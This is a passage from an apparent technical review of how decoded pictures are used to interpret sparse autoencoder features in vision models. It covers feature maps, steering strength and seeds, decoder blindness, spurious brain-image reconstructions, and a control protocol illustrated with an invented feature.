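Gaps in a map can also mislead. *Ptolemy* (2026), which maps data analysis steps instead of image features, warns that regions that look empty often contain points the map doesn't display. On the CLIP map, any of the 57,000 omitted features could belong in a gap.

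### Later maps

The clearest later example is Goodfire's *Painting with concepts using diffusion model latents* (2025). It maps all 10,240 features of an SAE trained on down.2.1, the block of SDXL Turbo that Surkov and colleagues had associated with composition. UMAP positions the features on the map, and SDXL Turbo draws each feature's icon in one denoising step from an empty prompt, while steered towards that feature.

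Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an AI model from Anthropic, labelled each feature from three images drawn with different random seeds, so its labels describe only what steering produces. Gemini also used images that activate the feature when it labelled CLIP's features, so the two sets of labels describe different things.

The map has regions for architecture, hats, vehicles and facial features. Some features are surprisingly specific for such an early block, including ones for Munch's *The Scream*, the Oval Office and the Bitcoin logo. Others represent position, including one active only in the corners of images and another only along the top edge. Goodfire warns that the icons and labels of these features are often misleading, because a picture can't easily show an abstract boundary.

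The same work shows why a map of single features is incomplete. There were separate features for cats' eyes, close-ups of their faces and the fur around them, but none for a whole cat's head. A blend of features produced a cat's head, but the strongest of them alone produced only a strange creature. Goodfire finds such blends by factorising the features active in each image, and reports that three to eight groups usually work best. Carter and colleagues had wanted a similar factorisation for activation atlases, but Goodfire factorises one image at a time and the results don't appear on the map.

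Other projects have only some of the same elements. *Unboxing SDXL Turbo*, by Surkov, Wendler and colleagues, offers a library of more than 20,000 features, and a multistep demo by Surkov and colleagues has a button for feature icons. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) introduces DinoVision, a UMAP map of 32,000 concepts from the vision encoder DINOv2. Its images come from feature accentuation, a gradient method that exaggerates a feature in an existing image, so DinoVision isn't a decoder-drawn map.

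Zhao and colleagues also draw images from positions in a structured space, but their space represents one brain region or network unit at a time. Training places images that strongly excite that region or unit near one centre and images that strongly suppress it near another. Unlike position on a UMAP map, position in this space has a meaning that the researchers chose in advance. However, the space can't show how different features relate to one another.

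### Placing features by direction or by activity

Someone mapping features can place two of them close together because their dictionary directions are similar or because the same images activate them. Suppose an SAE has features for cows, horses and grass. The cow and horse directions may be similar because both add a large animal to an image. But if, of every 100 photographs that activate the cow feature, 70 also activate the grass feature and only two activate the horse feature, a map based on shared activations would put the cow feature next to the grass feature.

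*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which studies text models, scales the dictionary directions to equal length, applies UMAP to them, and uses the map only for exploration. *Interactive SAE Feature Explorer* offers both kinds of layout. DinoVision can draw links between concepts that often occur together, which adds information about activity without moving the points.

If a map places features by direction, neighbouring icons will tend to look alike because the decoder receives similar vectors, so their resemblance is weak evidence that the SAE has found a natural category. If the map places features by activity, the icons come from information that the layout didn't use. Neighbours with different icons may then be features that occur together but do different things, such as the cow and the grass features.

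### Choosing a template, a strength and a seed

The template determines which changes are visible. A feature for "three of something" needs something to multiply, and a feature for an object already in the template may seem to do nothing. Goodfire found a feature for fighting that made two animals face each other and bare their teeth. It also found one for hands on a distressed face, which appeared as paws on a monkey and as block-shaped arms on a Minecraft character. An icon drawn from an empty prompt can't show how a feature adapts to different subjects.

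In the follow-up, Daujotas reduced the activations of the template's own features to a fifth of their original values so that the chosen feature could override them more easily. This makes the icon clearer, but the edit no longer follows a single direction because it also changes all the template's features. The right comparison is therefore an image drawn from the weakened template without the added feature.

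Gu and colleagues edit several real images instead of relying on one template, and they show both lower and higher activations. Raising one SigLIP 2 feature, for example, added green herbs to three different pictures. Several images take more space than one icon, but they let a viewer see whether the effect is consistent.

The strength of an added feature affects how much of the template image survives. Suppose the template's embedding has length 20, and the feature's direction has length 1 and is at right angles to the embedding. If the feature's maximum activation in the dataset is 4, adding 4 units leaves a cosine of 0.98 with the template, so the picture may hardly change. Adding 30 units, 7.5 times the maximum, lowers the cosine to 0.55. The feature now dominates, but no photograph in the dataset activated it nearly as strongly. Daujotas reports that edits generally kept their image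 quality, but a reader who tried the demo found that adding features quickly gave the model unfamiliar inputs and spoiled its output.

One way to set the strength for a whole map is to use a multiple of each feature's maximum, which sets naturally strong features to higher values. If two features have maxima of 2 and 10, a multiple of 7.5 sets them to 15 and 75. The follow-up instead sets all features to the same value, and values from 20 to 150 worked well with Kandinsky. The best values were slightly different for Stable Cascade, another diffusion model, so they depend partly on the decoder. Xu and colleagues set the strength as a fraction of the typical length of the activation vectors at each denoising step, which makes edits easier to compare between steps.

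The seed matters whenever the decoder starts from random noise. Using the same seed for every icon makes differences between features easier to see, but a quirk of that seed can affect the whole map. If a feature visibly changes the image for half of all seeds, a map drawn with one seed has a 1 in 2 chance of missing it, and a map drawn with three seeds has a 1 in 8 chance. Gu and colleagues argue that iterative denoising makes it less certain that an image reflects the chosen feature, and they use a decoder that doesn't need it.

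## What a decoded picture can establish, and how to test it

If a fixed-decoder view uses the same random seed before and after steering, the added vector must have caused every difference between the two pictures. This result is reliable, but it applies only to that decoder, starting point and steering strength. People who look at a feature map usually want to know more, such as what the feature represents in the encoder or whether a classifier relies on it.

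### Changes that the decoder doesn't draw

If adding a vector *u* leaves the picture unchanged, so that *D(h + u) = D(h)*, the picture contains no information about *u*. Suppose an encoder describes a shape with three values. The decoder uses the first for the shape's brightness and the second for its colour, but doesn't use the third. A classifier that works from the same vector computes the logit

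h₁ + 4h₃

Adding *u* = (0, 0, 1) does not change the picture but raises the logit by 4. Someone who looked only at the pictures would conclude that the feature did nothing.

A decoder can fail to respond to a direction in this way because it is trained only to reconstruct pictures accurately. If a direction barely affects the reconstruction error, the decoder may never learn to use it, even if it matters a great deal to the classifier. Daujotas's features for text and fine compression artefacts may be examples.

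If a property is missing from the decoded picture, a simple classifier trained to predict it from *h* can help show whether it is also missing from the vector. If the classifier succeeds on new photographs, the vector contains the information and the decoder isn't drawing it. A decoder trained on other images may also succeed where the first one failed, as happened with the street-scene masks that Bordes and colleagues used. It also helps to calculate the difference in pixels, because a change can be real but too faint to see.

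### Objects that a generator leaves out

Some generators rarely produce certain kinds of object. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, compared 10,000 images from each of several GANs with 10,000 photographs. They used a segmentation network to assign every pixel to one of 336 classes, then calculated the average area of each class. People, cars and fences covered less area in images from a GAN trained on churches than in the photographs.

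For bedrooms, they combined these differences into a single distance, which was 428.4 for an older GAN, 85.2 for Progressive GAN and 22.6 for StyleGAN. Two random samples of real bedroom photographs differed by 5.57. So the better generators omitted less, but even StyleGAN generated too few doors, wardrobes and people.

To see what an omission looks like, Bau and colleagues took photographs containing these objects and searched for the closest images the generator could draw. The generator drew the scene as if nobody had been there, rather than blurring or distorting the people, so a viewer who hadn't seen the photograph would have no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

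The people could also be missing because the search failed. When Bau and colleagues searched the generator's input space, they couldn't accurately recover even images that the generator had made. They therefore searched for activations at an intermediate layer and let the later layers produce the image. The full generator makes every image through these later layers, so it can't produce anything they can't. This search was more than 99% accurate on the generator's own images. Photographs may be harder to search for, but the result makes a failed search a less likely explanation for the missing people.

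A successful reconstruction proves less, because the search may find activations that the early layers never produce. In that case, the full generator might still be unable to draw the image.

When an encoder's vectors can be decoded, a simpler check is to encode photographs that contain the object, decode the vectors, and count how often the object appears in the decoded pictures. If people are usually missing from them, an icon without people is no evidence about whether a feature represents people.

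### Convincing pictures from shuffled brain data

Generators also add things. When Bau and colleagues used a bedroom generator to reconstruct a photograph of a dining table with a white tablecloth, the table came out looking like a bed with a white sheet. In *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024) examined a more serious case, in which realistic pictures reconstructed from people's brain activity seemed to show what they had seen in the scanner.

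The study tested two methods that use regression to predict image features, including CLIP features, from a brain scan, then use a diffusion model to generate a picture from those features. Both had produced impressive results on the Natural Scenes Dataset, a large collection of brain scans from people looking at photographs.

For one of the methods, Takagi and Nishimoto generated five pictures for each test image and showed the one most similar to it. Shirakawa and colleagues repeated this after shuffling each voxel's values (a voxel is a small volume of the brain) across the test images, which should destroy all information about what the person saw. They could still find convincing pictures by choosing the best of five.

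This is partly because the test images were not very varied. The captions of the dataset's photographs formed only about 40 clusters, such as aeroplanes, giraffes and tennis, and the training and test images shared them. If each generated picture fell at random into one of 40 equally common clusters, a single picture would match the test image's cluster 2.5% of the time. At least one of five pictures would match 12% of the time, giving about 120 good examples per 1,000 test images. The other method, Brain-Diffuser, did not involve this kind of selection.

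Shirakawa and colleagues then tested the predicted features directly. For Brain-Diffuser, they checked whether the CLIP features predicted from a scan were closer to those of the correct test image than to those of any of 8,859 training images. This happened almost 0% of the time. They also removed one cluster at a time from the training data and tested the methods on the removed cluster. The predictions moved towards other clusters, and often none of the predictions matched the correct one.

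A common but easier test checks only whether the prediction is closer to the correct image than to one other test image. Predictions for the removed clusters often beat the 50% chance level on this test, so a good score doesn't show that a method can reconstruct new kinds of image.

Linear regression explains part of the failure. For any brain scan, the predicted feature vector is a weighted sum of the feature vectors in the training data:

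ŷ = m₁y₁ + m₂y₂ + m₃y₃ + …

Suppose a decoder's training data contain only aeroplanes, with features (1, 0, 0), and giraffes, with features (0, 1, 0). The third value of every prediction will then be 0, so if skiers have the features (0, 0, 1), no brain scan can lead to a picture of a skier. Shirakawa and colleagues call this output dimension collapse. In their simulations, training on more clusters of data improved predictions for new clusters.

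The generator was also part of the problem. When Shirakawa and colleagues used brain scans of people looking at simple geometric shapes, the methods still produced realistic pictures that looked nothing like the shapes. In a recovery check, they gave the generator the test image's true features instead of predicted ones. The resulting pictures had roughly the right subject but didn't closely resemble the original, so even perfect predictions from brain activity would not have reproduced the image closely.

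The study covers only two methods. Majima and Kamitani, who took part in it, had helped develop the older method that did better in these comparisons, so an independent comparison would be useful. But the result with shuffled scans doesn't depend on how the older method performed. A later paper, *Advancing credibility and transparency in brain-to-image reconstruction research* (2025), reanalyses another study, by Koide-Majima, Nishimoto and Majima.

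In a fixed-decoder view, the vector usually comes directly from an encoder, so there is no regression to introduce errors. The recovery check is still useful because, if *D(h)* already gets a detail of the photograph wrong, a change in that detail after steering is weak evidence about the feature. Anyone who shows the clearest of five seeds for a feature should also show the clearest of five for each control.

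### Vectors that no photograph produces

A decoder may be unreliable on vectors far from those of the photographs it was trained on, and steering can easily produce such vectors. How far a vector can safely be pushed depends on the direction. If the vectors of photographs have a standard deviation of 10 along one direction and 0.5 along another, a push of 30 units is 3 standard deviations in the first direction and 60 in the second. The training data may include a few vectors as extreme as the first, but none close to the second.

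*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* set the steered features to 150 at every patch of the image, because higher values made no further difference. Some features still had little or no effect on CLIP's output. One explanation the paper considers is that these features normally work together with others, so raising one alone pushes the activations outside their usual range.

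Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, set features to 50 and found that the image generator sometimes returned partly or completely noisy pictures. Viewers can at least see from the noise that something is wrong, whereas some decoders produce clean pictures from abnormal vectors.

To check whether a change in the picture comes from the feature or the decoder, researchers can start with activations that occur in photographs and raise the feature's strength gradually. If the change appears within the normal range and grows steadily, it probably isn't caused by the decoder handling an unfamiliar vector. If it appears only at ten times the feature's maximum, it may reflect the decoder more than the feature. Researchers can also set the feature to zero in photographs that activate it. This usually keeps the vector closer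 to the normal range, because most photographs don't activate any given SAE feature.

### Features that are interpretable but don't steer

Arad and colleagues found a gap in language models between what activates a feature and what the feature does, and the same gap occurs in image encoders. *Steering CLIP’s vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* measures effects without drawing pictures. It compares the probabilities that CLIP gives to thousands of words before and after steering, and adds up the squared changes. The sum is close to 1 if all the probability moves to one word, and about 1/*n* if it spreads evenly over *n* words.

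Of 12,000 features from one layer, 1,322 (11%) scored above 0.1, and about 100 moved all the probability to a single concept. The other 89% may still have effects. A feature that raises 30 outdoor words equally scores only about 0.03, and a feature may also have a clear effect that no word on the list describes.

Kulkarni and colleagues measured how interpretable and how steerable 65,536 SAE features are. A feature is interpretable on their measure if its activations closely follow CLIP's scores for some concept. They measured steering in LLaVA, which answers questions about images in text, by comparing its one-word answer with the feature's concept. They also measured it in an image generator that works like unCLIP, by comparing the steered picture with the 16 images that activate the feature most.

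| Features | LLaVA | Image generator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interpretable and steerable | 18.8% | 11.9% |
| Interpretable only | 19.9% | 14.5% |
| Steerable only | 25.0% | 42.8% |
| Neither | 36.3% | 30.8% |

In the image generator, 55% of the interpretable features were not steerable. These features are the closest available evidence for decoder blindness, because each responds to a recognisable concept, but raising the feature doesn't make the generator draw it. However, a noisy picture would also get a low steerability score, even if the decoder had responded strongly.

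The percentages also depend on the threshold for counting a feature as steerable. The researchers required a score above the average for all features, which meant many features had to fall below it. For LLaVA, they also tried a lower threshold, the average score of CLIP's own neurons, and the share of features that were interpretable but not steerable fell from 19.9% to 9.6%.

### What a classifier does with the same direction

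The same change in a vector can affect a decoder's picture and a classifier's scores differently. In the earlier example with three values, adding (0, 1, 0) changes the colour of the shape but not the logit, and adding (0, 0, 1) changes the logit but not the colour. Training the decoder separately from the classifier does nothing to make the effects on the picture and the scores match.

Kulkarni and colleagues compared how well 1,329 concepts steered LLaVA and the image generator, and found a correlation of only 0.06. The two systems use different versions and layers of CLIP, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the receiving network. Still, the result doesn't support the assumption that a direction effective in one system will be effective in another.

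Xu and colleagues found a similar difference when they suppressed features for artistic styles in two generators. Suppression strongly reduced the mosaic style but had little effect on the neon-lines style in one generator, and did the reverse in the other. Each generator again had its own SAE.

To find out whether a classifier relies on a direction, researchers have to intervene in the classifier. They can add the direction to its activation vector, run the remaining layers and record the scores. They can also remove the feature from photographs that activate it and count how many answers change.

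### A test protocol

No single test deals with all these problems, but together they can rule out most of the simpler mistakes.

| Test | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Add random directions of equal length | Any push of this size would have the same effect | Whether the direction has one meaning |
| Use several starting images and seeds | The effect comes from one template or one noise pattern | Habits of the decoder that appear in every picture |
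| Raise the strength in steps | The effect appears only at abnormal strengths | Whether the normal effect is specific to the feature |
| Re-encode the picture | The decoder drew something that doesn't activate the feature | Which parts of the picture activate it |
| Use a second decoder | The effect is a quirk of the first decoder | Biases that both decoders learned from similar photographs |
| Intervene in the original network | Only the decoder responds to the direction | What the direction looks like |

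Random directions are a weak control. A random direction in a 1,280-dimensional space has on average only 20/1,280, or 1.6%, of its squared length in any given set of 20 dimensions. If a decoder responds mainly to 20 dimensions, a random push of length 8 moves the vector by only about 1 unit within them. A push of the same length along a feature's direction that lies entirely within those dimensions moves it by 8 units, even if the feature mixes several unrelated properties.

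Random vectors can also serve as a baseline for checking what activates a feature, although this doesn't test the decoder. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) looked for features that respond to nearly all the ImageNet classes in a natural group, such as whales, and to no others. They found 479 among the SAE features for DINOv2 and 6 among the same number of random vectors.

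Other features from the same dictionary are a stronger control for steering, and Xu and colleagues used them in their experiment on styles. When they suppressed the matching feature, a classifier failed to recognise the style in 53.8% of images from one generator and 44.0% from the other. When they suppressed the feature for another style instead, the figures were 3.5% and 1.2%. They picked the best of 15 SAEs for each generator, which probably raises the first two figures but is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

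Researchers should choose the starting images and seeds before looking at the results. The people who judge the pictures shouldn't know which ones come from the feature and which from a control.

Bordes and colleagues re-encoded pictures decoded from unaltered vectors. For a steered picture, the best check is to re-encode it and compare the change in the chosen feature's activation with the changes in all the others. If the chosen feature's activation rises by 3 but those of 50 other features rise just as much, the picture contains many changes, and the feature's label may describe only one of them.

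A second decoder is most informative if its training photographs and design differ from those of the first. Two decoders trained on the same photographs could both draw grass under every cow because the cows in those photographs usually stood on grass.

### The protocol applied to an invented feature

Suppose an SAE has a feature whose icon shows a bicycle covered in rust, and someone has labelled the feature "rust". The feature and all the numbers here are made up.

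1. **Controls.** The researchers steer the same bicycle with 99 other features at equal length, and people rate all 100 pictures for rust without knowing which is which. The chosen feature scores highest. If it were no different from the others, this would happen by chance once in 100 experiments.
2. **Starting images and seeds.** With ten templates and five seeds each, the feature adds rust to bicycles, ships and gates. It also adds a dark crust to bread and rough brown patches to leaves. "Brown, rough surface" is now a better label than "rust".
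3. **Strengths.** The feature's activation never exceeds 4 in photographs. The brown patches appear at a strength of 2 and the roughness at 3. Holes appear in the metal only at 12, so the researchers don't count them as part of the feature's normal effect.
4. **Re-encoding.** The original picture of the bicycle activates the feature at 0.1, and the picture steered at a strength of 4 activates it at 3.1. When the researchers paint the bicycle a smooth brown in an image editor, the activation is only 0.4. So colour alone doesn't explain the response.
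5. **Second decoder.** A decoder trained on different photographs also draws rough brown patches, but without the bright orange edges that the first one drew. The edges probably came from the first decoder.
6. **Original network.** A classifier built on the encoder recognises shipwrecks. Adding the feature at a strength of 4 to photographs of intact ships raises the "wreck" logit by 0.3, compared with 0.2 for a typical control feature. Setting the feature to zero in 200 photographs of wrecks changes only three answers.

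The researchers can now say that, at normal strengths, the feature makes two decoders draw brown, rough surfaces, and that pictures of such surfaces activate it. They have little evidence that the classifier uses the feature to recognise wrecks, although rust would have been a plausible clue.

If removing the feature had instead changed 120 of the 200 answers while both decoders still drew the same bicycle, the classifier would depend on something that neither decoder draws. The researchers would then have to study the feature by examining the photographs that activate it and making further changes to the classifier.
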